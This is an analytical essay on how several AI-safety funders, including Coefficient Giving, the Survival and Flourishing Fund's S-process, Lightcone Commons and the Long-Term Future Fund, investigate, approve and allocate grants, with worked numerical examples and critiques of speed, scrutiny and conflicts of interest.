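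Moskovitz and Tuna are less involved in individual grants than they once were. An early wording of the 50/40/10 rule named Tuna and Karnofsky as the two people a program officer had to convince. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with the Stanford University philanthropy centre PACS, Tuna said that they now hire grantmakers with deep expertise and trust their judgment. She did not at first share her colleagues' urgency about AI, but changed her mind partly because she trusted them.

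Coefficient Giving's board and Good Ventures make some of the larger decisions about how to divide the money. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, whose board, according to GiveWell, decided to set aside money for GiveWell in 2026. Good Ventures can also stop funding a whole field, as it did with several in 2024.

After payment, the investigator usually contacts the grantee every six months by phone or with a form. For most grants, these informal updates replace written reports. Open Philanthropy also surveyed its grantees twice a year about their experience of the process. If a grant is eligible for renewal, staff investigate again as it nears its end, paying more attention to what the grantee has achieved. If they decide against renewal, the funding stops when the grant ends. Renewal is therefore the main point at which a grantee can lose funding because of poor results, and renewal decisions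 come less often when grants are longer.

### The faster procedure of 2026

By those older figures, a typical grant took two to five months from the first call to the payment. In spring 2026, staff members George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up the process. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, moved decisions closer to the grantmakers who know each case best, and cut steps that caused delay.

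The single sign-off replaces the discussion with senior leadership that used to precede approval. The announcement does not list the steps that staff removed, so it is unclear what else has gone and whether the 50/40/10 rule still applies. The phrase "active sign-off" suggests that other people may still see a grant and be able to object, without having to approve it.

The staff have cut steps, especially for grants that are clearly above the bar. This makes sense for a long-standing grantee with a good record. With a new grantee, staff have to decide that the case is clear before doing the work that would normally show it, so they may skip the check that would have corrected a mistaken first impression.

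Coefficient Giving cites a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, as an example of its new speed. Staff approved the grant 12 days after first speaking to him. It pays for the launch of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten reports a target of 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027.

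The old procedure allowed approvals within a week, but mostly for small or urgent grants and familiar grantees. This grant was $10 million, a large sum for an institute that did not yet exist. The staff may have had good reason to hurry. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, recounts that Tsimerman had announced he was joining OpenAI before he founded the institute with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Nobody can learn in 12 days whether mathematicians new to the subject will do useful safety research, but three months of phone calls might not have settled it either. The grant seems a fair price for trying, provided the staff review the first semester carefully before they pay for a much larger one.

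### Three large grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The table compares three of them with what the same grantees received before.

| Grantee | New grant | Period | Per year | Earlier support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108M, plus $52M with conditions | not stated | unknown | none, newly founded |
| Redwood Research | over $70M | two years | over $35M | $10.7M over 18 months from 2022, about $7M a year |
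| Epoch AI | $68M | three years | about $23M | $25.1M from June 2022 to July 2026, about $6M a year |

Coefficient Giving's $160M grant to Resolution is the boldest of these. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026, the month before Resolution announced the grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Under the old procedure, the investigation alone might have taken several times as long.

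But the founders were well known. Irving was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, and other founders came from its alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme. Although the organisation was new, grantmaking staff could judge the founders' years of earlier work.

Resolution gets the last $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so these conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers Resolution never hires. The conditions don't depend on what the research finds, so Resolution could in theory collect the full $160 million without making progress on alignment. That is defensible, because clearly showing that alignment is harder than people think would also be valuable, and paying for results would tempt researchers to exaggerate. But Coefficient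 Giving's staff can judge whether the money is buying good research only through their later reviews.

Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now. In the early years, Toner's colleagues sometimes offered part of the money an applicant wanted, hoping other funders would join in, which tested whether anyone else believed in the project. No other funder has yet had to decide whether to back Resolution, although it hopes to raise money from several sources later.

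Redwood has a longer record. It did early work on AI control, finding ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and its chief scientist helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million. That is about half of Coefficient Giving's total, so it may be the first year's share.

The payments to Epoch AI are easier to follow because Epoch AI's *Support us* lists them individually. It records $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a third of the promised $68 million. That payment is nearly as much as all of Coefficient Giving's earlier grants to Epoch combined, and more than twice the "over ten million dollars" that Epoch AI (2026) reported raising from all sources in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the only other donor listed for October, gave $451,000.

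Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, while its money from Coefficient Giving will rise almost fourfold. Coefficient Giving's staff encourage such growth by asking their strongest grantees how they could use more money, especially for computing power and competitive salaries. This is Levine's question about twice the budget, asked on a much larger scale. It can uncover good plans that an applicant was too timid to propose, but few organisations will tell their main funder that they are already the right size.

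### Project Tailwind and the short-timelines team

Coefficient Giving also tries to create grantees. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, supported by talent scouts and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. Staff are also approaching likely founders directly, and think many of the best candidates work at AI companies.

Coefficient Giving offers grants in stages, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million give founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Exceptional teams can receive from $20 million to over $200 million. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch it at a short meeting, after which the staff aim to decide quickly. The staff automatically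 reject proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated, and they do not promise everyone a reply.

Making grants in stages is a sensible substitute for a long investigation when there is no track record to investigate. A small grant gives the funder a few months of evidence about the founders, and the funder can then decline to give more. But this early evidence is a weak guide to whether a project will reduce risk. Founders can apply for seed money within three months of receiving pre-seed money if an early test goes well. By then they may have hired people, built a prototype or attracted interest, but they will hardly have reduced any risk. The programme warns applicants that their intended result, avoiding a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure.

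In 2025 Claire Zabel launched the separate team that plans for short timelines. The other AI teams divide the work by subject. Because the organisation's forecast is so uncertain, it helps to have a separate team that can argue for work that only makes sense on a short schedule, while the others can still support projects that need a decade.

### How Longview and Macroscopic differ

Longview's staff also investigate grants and argue for them in writing, but they often write for a donor who makes the final decision. Longview says its advisory team also invites wealthy people to private meetings with experts. A recommendation includes a plan for monitoring the grant and reporting what it achieves. Once a recommendation is approved, Longview says, staff check the recipient's governance, its legal registration and any big changes it expects.

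A donor who can refuse a grant provides a second check on the adviser's judgment, which the legal approval at Good Ventures does not. But the donor usually knows much less than the adviser, and Coefficient Giving sees this as the weakness of deciding this way. Needing the donor's agreement probably favours projects that are easy to explain to a newcomer.

Longview avoids the problem in its Frontier AI Fund, where donors hand over the choice of grants in advance. The fund has supported organisations that work on communications and advocacy as well as research. It can respond to urgent needs and help start new organisations, so it overlaps a good deal with Coefficient Giving, but its average grant is about a third the size of Coefficient Giving's.

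Longview sometimes asks for proposals, but otherwise its staff look for projects themselves. Macroscopic relies even more on its own searches. Applicants can email it, but most get no reply. Macroscopic also does not seek donations, so it does not need to choose projects that will attract new donors.

Macroscopic's grants differ from Coefficient Giving's mainly in subject. The EA Forum's profile of Macroscopic lists three concerns: conflict involving advanced AI, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Past grantees include the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a programme at New York University on the minds of animals and AI systems. Macroscopic's investments include shares in Anthropic from two early funding rounds.

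Because of these differences, an applicant rejected by one funder may succeed with another. Work on AI welfare, for example, may seem marginal to one funder but central to another. The field also gets a second opinion on such work, but only if the funders judge independently. When the FTX Future Fund still existed, Longview's staff said that AI grants from one of their funds would draw heavily on outside expertise, including that of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Longview now has its own AI grantmakers, which should make its agreement with Coefficient Giving more informative than it was then.

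### Speed against scrutiny

Suppose transformative AI is three years away and a grantee's work is useful only until then. A second review that takes a month uses up one thirty-sixth of that time, or about 3% of the grant's value. If the reviewer can recognise worthless projects, and the money goes to ordinary ones instead, catching one worthless grant in every 36 makes up for the delay. If transformative AI is 20 years away, one in 240 is enough. If a bad grant does as much harm as an ordinary one does good, catching it is worth twice as much, so the reviewer needs to catch only half as many.

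This makes a month's delay seem to do little harm, even with short timelines. But reviewers also make mistakes, and some of those mistakes do great harm in hits-based giving. If a few grants produce nearly all the benefit, a reviewer who blocks one in 20 future successes destroys about 5% of the portfolio's value, which is more than the month's delay would. Reviews also take up scarce staff time, because Coefficient Giving has more promising projects than its staff can investigate.

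The value of a second opinion therefore depends on which problems a colleague can catch. A colleague can spot a false claim, a conflict of interest or a budget that makes no sense, and might also notice a way for the grant to do harm that an enthusiastic investigator has missed. Requiring more people to approve a grant won't help identify the research projects that will succeed, because nobody can do that reliably.

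That is a reason to match the scrutiny to a grant's possible harm as well as its size. If Tsimerman's semester of mathematics fails, the likely loss is $10 million and some mathematicians' time. Epoch AI's work could do harm as well as good. Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, and it built a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. Its data also help governments and the public understand where AI is heading, and the grant may well be a good one. But before paying out $68 million, the funder should have to convince someone who doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

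Coefficient Giving defends its approach partly by arguing that the people closest to a grant know it best. Tuna also says that waiting can do harm. Her organisation identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more research, and children suffered irreversible harm in the meantime. The regret is justified, but the example favours her argument because everyone agrees that lead is bad for children. For many AI grants, it is unclear whether the project will help at all, and more investigation can sometimes answer that question.

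The faster procedure is also a smaller change than it seems. In Toner's account, senior staff already hoped that, as they built trust with each investigator, they would eventually need only to spot-check a claim or two. Coefficient Giving is now hiring aggressively, so some of its grantmakers will have had little time to earn that trust. An approver who works closely with the investigator will understand the case, but is also more likely to share the investigator's friends and assumptions.

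Coefficient Giving could test whether the lost scrutiny matters, because its investigators already forecast how each grant will turn out. If grants with a single sign-off do worse against those forecasts than earlier grants did, the staff have cut too much scrutiny. Results for the biggest commitments will take a while, because Redwood's grant runs until about 2028 and Epoch's until 2029.

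## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its recommenders' judgments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sometimes pays for projects that most of its part-time recommenders would have turned down. The recommenders don't have to agree on a list of grants. Each directs a share of the money, and a computer program works out the grants from what each person separately considers most valuable. The fund calls this the S-process, with the S standing for simulation, because recommenders and donors use an app to see how different judgments would change the grants. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's description, *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*.

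### How the algorithm divides the money

Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, called a marginal value function, which shows the value of giving that applicant one more dollar at every level of funding. The recommender decides how much the first dollar is worth, when additional money stops being useful, and how the curve falls in between. For a researcher who needs one year's salary, the curve might start high and reach zero at $150,000. For a large organisation, it might start lower but stay above zero for several million dollars.

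The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders. Tallinn might put a high value on the first million dollars he entrusts to a recommender and a lower value on the fifth million, since by then that person will have funded their favourite projects. These curves determine how much money each recommender directs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and four-time recommender, summarizes the rule in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) as everyone taking turns giving to whichever remaining option they value most. Each payment lowers the value of the next dollar to that project, so a recommender's money eventually goes to other projects too.

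Over a series of meetings, the recommenders look at the simulated grants, argue about them and revise their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. Their curves become final at the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can then adjust the grants, and he has no obligation to follow the recommendations.

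### A worked example

Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, A and B, steer $300,000 each. A thinks the first dollar to project X does 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at $400,000. A's value for project Y starts at 6 and falls linearly to zero at $300,000, and A sees no value in project Z. B's value for Z starts at 8 and falls linearly to zero at $400,000. B's value for X starts at 2 and falls linearly to zero at $200,000, and B sees no value in Y.

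A gives only to X at first. Once X has $160,000, its next dollar is worth 6, the same as Y's first dollar, so A starts giving to both. The budget runs out when X has about $222,000 and Y about $78,000. At that point another dollar is worth 4.44 in either project, so A couldn't do better by moving money between them. B gives all $300,000 to Z, because B thinks even the last dollar there does as much good as the first dollar to X would.

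The table compares this with a committee that requires its members' scores for the first dollar to average at least 5. The Long-Term Future Fund's committee works more like that one.

| Project | A's score | B's score | Mean | S-process grant | Committee grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6 | $222,000 | up to $400,000 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 3 | $78,000 | none |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 4 | $300,000 | none |

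Z, which the committee would have rejected, gets half of all the money because one enthusiastic recommender is enough for a project to be funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and it warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion.

The grants depend on how much the donor trusts each recommender as well as on the recommenders' scores. With the same scores, if the donor let A direct $400,000 and B $200,000, X would get about $267,000, Y about $133,000 and Z $200,000.

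A rule like this is good at finding unusual projects. If only one evaluator in ten would recognise a project as excellent, and 12 people judge it independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will want to fund it. A majority vote would almost certainly reject it. But the rule can also let harmful projects through. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 will do so.

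The real risk is probably lower, because recommenders read each other's notes and can warn an enthusiast about a danger. The enthusiast's budget also limits the size of the grant, and Tallinn can refuse to pay. Still, the rule better suits a donor who worries more about missing a great project than about funding a harmful one.

### Tallinn's priorities and the 2025 round

Tallinn gives the recommenders written guidance on what he wants to fund. Shapira (2026), a recommender in the 2026 round, summarises it in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. The top priority is reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, and Tallinn divides work to reduce it into restrictive and constructive efforts.

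Restrictive efforts would slow or control AI development. They include certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that can veto the release of large models, and global off switches. Constructive efforts start from the assumption that advanced AI may come anyway. They include safety guidelines with checkable numerical limits, chips that report on their use or shut down automatically, and ways to make humans collectively more intelligent. Tallinn is also interested in "protective moralities", moral ideas that might lead an AI to treat people well even if humans could not control it.

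In practice the recommenders have a lot of freedom. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that some of the money outside AI and biosecurity went to work on fertility, longevity and memetics. Earlier funding also went to advocacy for the legal rights of rivers.

In 2025 the fund divided its 12 recommenders into three tracks. Recommenders on the freedom track looked for ways to prevent governments or companies from using AI to concentrate authority. Those on the fairness track looked for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. The main track covered these aims and everything else. Applicants could ask to be considered by either special track, but recommenders could fund eligible applications from any track, and often did.

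The fund also created a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The table shows how much of the $34.3 million each track directed.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Expected | Directed | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6 | $6–12M | $15.0M | $2.5M |
| Freedom track | 3 | $2–4M | $14.0M | $4.7M |
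| Fairness track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | no estimate | $3.6M | none |

Three people on the freedom track directed about 41% of the money, nearly eight times as much as the three on the fairness track. The most likely explanation is that Tallinn trusted these three people's judgment. The track's subject doesn't explain the difference, because applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.1 million. Pledges to match other donors' gifts may also have contributed, since the algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them.

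A project can get a grant without much agreement among recommenders. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 had support from only one track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. A track contains several people, so more than one of them may have liked a project. These 30 were mostly smaller grants, together worth about 13% of the total, but some large grants also depended on one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, got $1.6 million, of which the main track contributed only $46,000.

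The Synthetic Mean Recommender helped the opposite kind of organisation, one that many recommenders liked but none ranked near the top. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, more than all three tracks together. This correction is small, at about a tenth of the money overall, but sensible, because an algorithm that favours enthusiasm can neglect good, familiar organisations that every recommender expects someone else to fund.

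Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disown it, but they can't block it. The list of recommended grants included $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, even though at least two recommenders disowned that grant, and $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, which at least one disowned.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the same three tracks and numbers of recommenders. It planned to announce the tracks' results in September and the results of its separate themed rounds by the end of November. The 2025 round is the latest with full results available. The final total is hard to predict because Tallinn decides it only after seeing what the recommenders want to fund.

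### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A full round takes six to eight months, so the fund also makes faster speculation grants. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses speculators, who can approve requests throughout the year. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, speculators approved over $8 million.

A speculation grant has also become the normal way into the main round. Only applicants who get one are guaranteed consideration. Recommenders can add an application that every speculator passed over, but they rarely do, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A project therefore usually needs one speculator to let it in and one recommender to fund it, and the two can have quite different views.

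If the eventual recommendation is larger than the speculation grant, the applicant receives the difference; otherwise, the applicant keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. In 2025, for example, the Secure AI Project had $520,000 from speculators and a recommendation of $383,000, so it kept the $520,000. The fund also repays speculators' budgets when it settles these grants, which gives speculators a reason to back projects that recommenders will like.

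In 2025, speculators awarded about $7.7 million to organisations on the final list, and only $0.6 million of it went beyond what the recommenders later endorsed. These figures may overstate how well the speculators predicted the recommendations, because they exclude any organisation that received a speculation grant but no recommendation, which would be the worst kind of miss.

Applicants in 2025 could also choose to receive some of their funding as a matching pledge. They picked the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for every dollar that others gave, and lost any part of the pledge they had not claimed by a deadline. FAR.AI accepted a pledge of $719,000 at the lowest rate, 25 cents, so it had to raise nearly $2.9 million from others to claim all of it. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for every dollar and needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

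The algorithm gave these applicants a boost because their pledges would bring in outside money. That is reasonable if the outside donors would otherwise have spent the money on something much less useful. If they would have given to the same organisation anyway, the pledge adds nothing, and if they would have given to a better AI safety project, it does harm. The size of a match is little evidence of which is true, yet it can raise an applicant's grant. The fund also hopes that pledges will make its grantees less dependent on it, which is a stronger argument for pledges than the money they attract.

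### What recommenders complain about

When Mowshowitz first served as a recommender in 2021, he struggled to find applications worth funding, but by 2024 he had too many. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had put in far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics.

The 2026 round made this worse. Recommenders faced about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, but the fund still expected them to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. Mowshowitz, who had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier years, sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down". In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he had also planned a new edition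 of his public guide to nonprofits in 2026 but had not found the time.

This shortage of time probably affects which applicants succeed. An applicant needs only one recommender as a champion, and a recommender with nine minutes to spare will more easily champion a group they already know than strangers with a good project, who have to make their case in a few paragraphs.

Another recommender on the 2026 main track published a much harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had asked him to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating his interest in each, which leaves about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that he thought he had not read any in full. The software had many bugs and sometimes deleted his notes. A colleague from the same round endorsed everything he wrote and added that the fund had suggested waiting until September to write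 publicly about the problem that worried them most.

His most important criticism is that recommenders' curves often don't match what they believe. One experienced recommender had drawn curves that gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and changed some of them when he objected. The colleague who endorsed the post suspected he was that recommender, and thought the figure had made more sense in context. Small errors of this kind can change the grants a lot. In the worked example, if A carelessly marks X as unable to use more than $200,000, instead of $400,000, X's grant falls from $222,000 to $143,000 and Y's doubles to $157,000, although A still gives both the same score for the first dollar.

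He also thought recommenders paid too little attention to what other donors would do. If Good Ventures is going to fund an organisation fully anyway, the SFF's money would do more good elsewhere. In the example, if another donor is certain to give X $200,000, A should give it only $111,000 and spend the remaining $189,000 on Y. If A doesn't know about the other donor and gives $222,000 as before, X ends up with $422,000, which is more than even A thinks it can use.

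The fund would find this hard to fix because its recommenders change from year to year. Nobody has the job of following an applicant over time, as a program officer at Coefficient Giving does, and most recommenders lack the private information that full-time grantmakers collect. Changing the recommenders lets Tallinn hear from people with new ideas, but it also means that many recommenders are learning the job while they decide where millions of dollars should go.

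The head of the Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the fund, replied in the comments that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 applications but form an opinion on only 50. The edit log showed that the software had reverted one of the critic's notes to an older version and cut off three others, and the company offered to restore them. A bug affecting three applications had made the skimming task impossible to finish, and the programmers fixed it within a day of the first report. The company's head accepted that the software was not always good enough and promised to interview recommenders after the round.

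These corrections matter, but they do not resolve the main complaints. Forming fifty opinions in 30 hours still allows only 36 minutes for each, with no time left for skimming or meetings. The reply also did not address the badly drawn curves or the lack of institutional memory. It was more persuasive about the long application form, because a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would take up time that recommenders could spend on careful ones.

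The critic considered the fund clearly better than having no such fund, and he liked the basic idea of letting recommenders with different viewpoints each fund their favourites while the donor keeps control. He guessed that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. At the low end of that guess, switching to a better procedure would do almost as much good as doubling the budget. Mowshowitz agreed with his specific criticisms but viewed the fund more positively overall.

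### What Lightcone Commons changes

Habryka's answer to these problems is Lightcone Commons, which runs the S-process for many donors at once. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how the donors share costs. Suppose one donor wants a project to receive $100,000 and another wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first donor pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000.

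This gives the less keen donor a reason to hide their interest, since the other might then pay for everything. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system to some extent, but not without it being obvious. That may be true among donors and evaluators who know each other well, and the SFF excludes those who try. This exclusion will be harder to enforce if the platform attracts dozens of wealthy newcomers, as Habryka hopes.

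Donors can defer to evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both. They can see every application and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. Habryka suggests that donors without a trusted evaluator spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and watching recorded debates, and that those who want to choose projects directly allow about 50 hours. At the end of a round, donors must approve the final allocation and pay within two months. Those who fail to pay cannot take part again. No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant, so one strong supporter is still enough to get a project funded.

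The biggest relief for evaluators on the new platform is that they may ignore applications outside their field. Mowshowitz, who signed up for the first round, planned to do so. The SFF's rule that every recommender must skim every application guaranteed each applicant a glance from several people. On the new platform, an unusual project may have no evaluator who covers its subject. But a 20-second glance did little for applicants, and a screening team reads all the applications as they arrive.

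Habryka has also dropped the rules that evaluators must attend meetings and that applicants need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. The software treats matching pledges like any other evidence about a project, so an evaluator has to decide whether the match would bring in new money. The application has only four required sections, and the platform also imports recent applications made to the Long-Term Future Fund, to Manifund and through grantmaking.ai. If the SFF operator's warning about short forms is right, the screening team will soon have a lot of work.

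For projects that can't wait for the next quarterly round, donors can give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. This resembles how the SFF settles speculation grants, and it rewards people for backing projects early if evaluators later agree with them.

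Donors pay fees on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluator and 3% to the platform, with lower rates for very large donors. If a $20 million round went entirely through evaluators at the full rate, the evaluators would share $400,000 and the platform would receive $600,000. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000. Habryka expects newcomers to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 on each round, so the work should pay well enough to attract capable people.

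The weakness of this fee is that it depends on how much money donors entrust to an evaluator, regardless of how the grants turn out. Donors get so little feedback on AI safety grants that they will have to judge evaluators mostly by their reputations and how convincing they sound. An evaluator who writes persuasively could therefore earn more than one with better judgment.

The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about $2 million each to the first round. Lightcone Commons has since settled that round's grants and published a report on them. Other funders have begun recruiting applicants through the platform. Applications to the Epistemics Fund, which the organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the platform's standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

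## Small grants by committee and by individual regrantors

If a grantmaker spends 20 hours investigating each application, at $100 an hour, each investigation costs $2,000. That is about 0.1% of Coefficient Giving's average grant of $1.8 million, but nearly 7% of a $30,000 grant. Most applications fail, and the funder also pays to investigate those. If it approves three in ten, it spends about $6,700 on investigations per grant made, or 22% of a $30,000 grant. The investigations would have to improve its choices a great deal to be worth that much.

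Many large funders therefore avoid small grants. But according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. Funders that do make small grants have to investigate each one less. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used a committee of part-time managers until it closed in August 2026. The FTX Future Fund and later Manifund gave budgets to regrantors, who could fund people they already knew about.

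### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

The LTFF assigned each application to one manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. Zhang and Parikh (2023), in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, put the threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that.

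Under this rule, a doubtful colleague could block a grant. If the investigator gave 4.5 and a colleague gave 1, the average of 2.75 would pass at a threshold of 2.5 but fail at 2.9. Often, though, no colleague gave a score. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that only one manager looked at most applications, while she provided a second check.

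The managers had little time for each application. They generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, alongside demanding jobs. In 2020 they received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Bergal then replaced the three rounds a year with rolling applications, and between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each. Even ten managers working ten hours a week would have had less than six hours per application that year.

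This slowed replies to applicants. The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but some people waited far longer. Bergal took much of the blame, and thought that part-timers with no real manager were badly suited to handling so many deadlines. She still defended rolling applications because they brought in projects that no other funder would have seen. The grants she considered great included those to SERI MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment.

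### What an extra donation would have bought

Zhang and Parikh pointed out that an extra donation to a fund like this pays for projects near the funding threshold, since the fund would support the best ones anyway. To show what those projects looked like, they ranked six months of applications by score and blended real ones into fictional examples. Each row of their table pairs an amount raised over six months with a grant that the fund would probably make only if it raised that much.

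| Raised in six months | Threshold | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not stated | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1M | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to try a new way of understanding what happens inside AI models |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests |
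| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research topic after an earlier grant had produced little |
| $10M | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly useful |

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. A mentor may be excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has shown some evidence of talent and commitment, but nothing exceptional. Such a grant is mostly a bet on the person's later career, and the managers would learn little about that by spending a few more hours on the proposal.

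The ranking is rough because managers scored carefully only when an application was close to the threshold. They were mainly judging whether a grant would pass, so a score of 4 does not mean twice the benefit of a score of 2.

The threshold also depended on how much donors had recently given, since the LTFF generally did not save money from year to year. An application with a score of 2.4 would have succeeded in October 2022 and failed that December. The higher bar made sense because money had become scarcer across the field by then, so each remaining dollar had better uses, though the change looks arbitrary to an applicant.

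In 2023 Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that others gave to the LTFF, after supplying about 40% of its money in earlier years. The match tripled the good a donor's dollar did if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have wasted its $2, but added nothing if it would have found an equally good use for the money. In their fundraising appeal, Zhang and Parikh told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something better by a factor of one to three, depending on what they believed Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with its money.

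### The disputed grants of 2019

The fund's most controversial period came earlier. In the April 2019 round, it made 21 grants worth $875,150. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during the round, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks to help spend it. Sempere (2021) recalled in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* that commenters scathingly criticised some of the fund's grants from this time.

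One unusual recommendation was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel popular in the movement, to give to winners of mathematics olympiads. A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which hosted the fund, had decided whether to fund them. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), CEA turned down a $20,000 grant for work on preventing burnout, at first for legal reasons. When the managers recommended a revised version, CEA refused again because it thought the project fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid for that project too.

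Some of the published reasons were thin. One manager, Alex Zhu, recommended grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He had founded a software company with one of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $50,000 in the same round, were to assess the quality of the three researchers' work.

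Oliver Habryka, another manager, was more open about his doubts. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka (2019) recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house, while admitting he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's competence. He also backed $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The center provided operational support to his own project, the website LessWrong, and was technically his employer. He gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, despite doubting that Turner's line of research would lead anywhere, because other researchers he trusted were enthusiastic about it.

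A funder who knows the applicant can investigate a small grant quickly. Habryka already knew far more about his housemate than he could have learned about a stranger in 20 hours. But that familiarity also makes the funder's judgment less trustworthy, and it is hard to remove the bias without losing the time saved.

In 2020 the fund published *Request for Feedback*, draft rules on conflicts of interest that would supplement CEA's rules on financial and professional ties. Under the draft, managers could not vote on a grant to a close relative, a current partner or a partner they had separated from within the past year. They could vote on a grant to a housemate or close friend, but they had to tell the other managers about the tie, and the fund would make it public if they voted and the grant went ahead. Managers did not have to disclose ordinary friendships.

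Several readers thought this was too lax and wanted managers to step aside for close friends as well. The draft's author replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a given project, and they were also the most likely to have ties to it. The whole fund could spend at most about an hour on each grant, which was too little time for those managers to pass on what they knew. If they stepped aside, their colleagues would either reject the grant or take their word for it, which would only hide the conflict.

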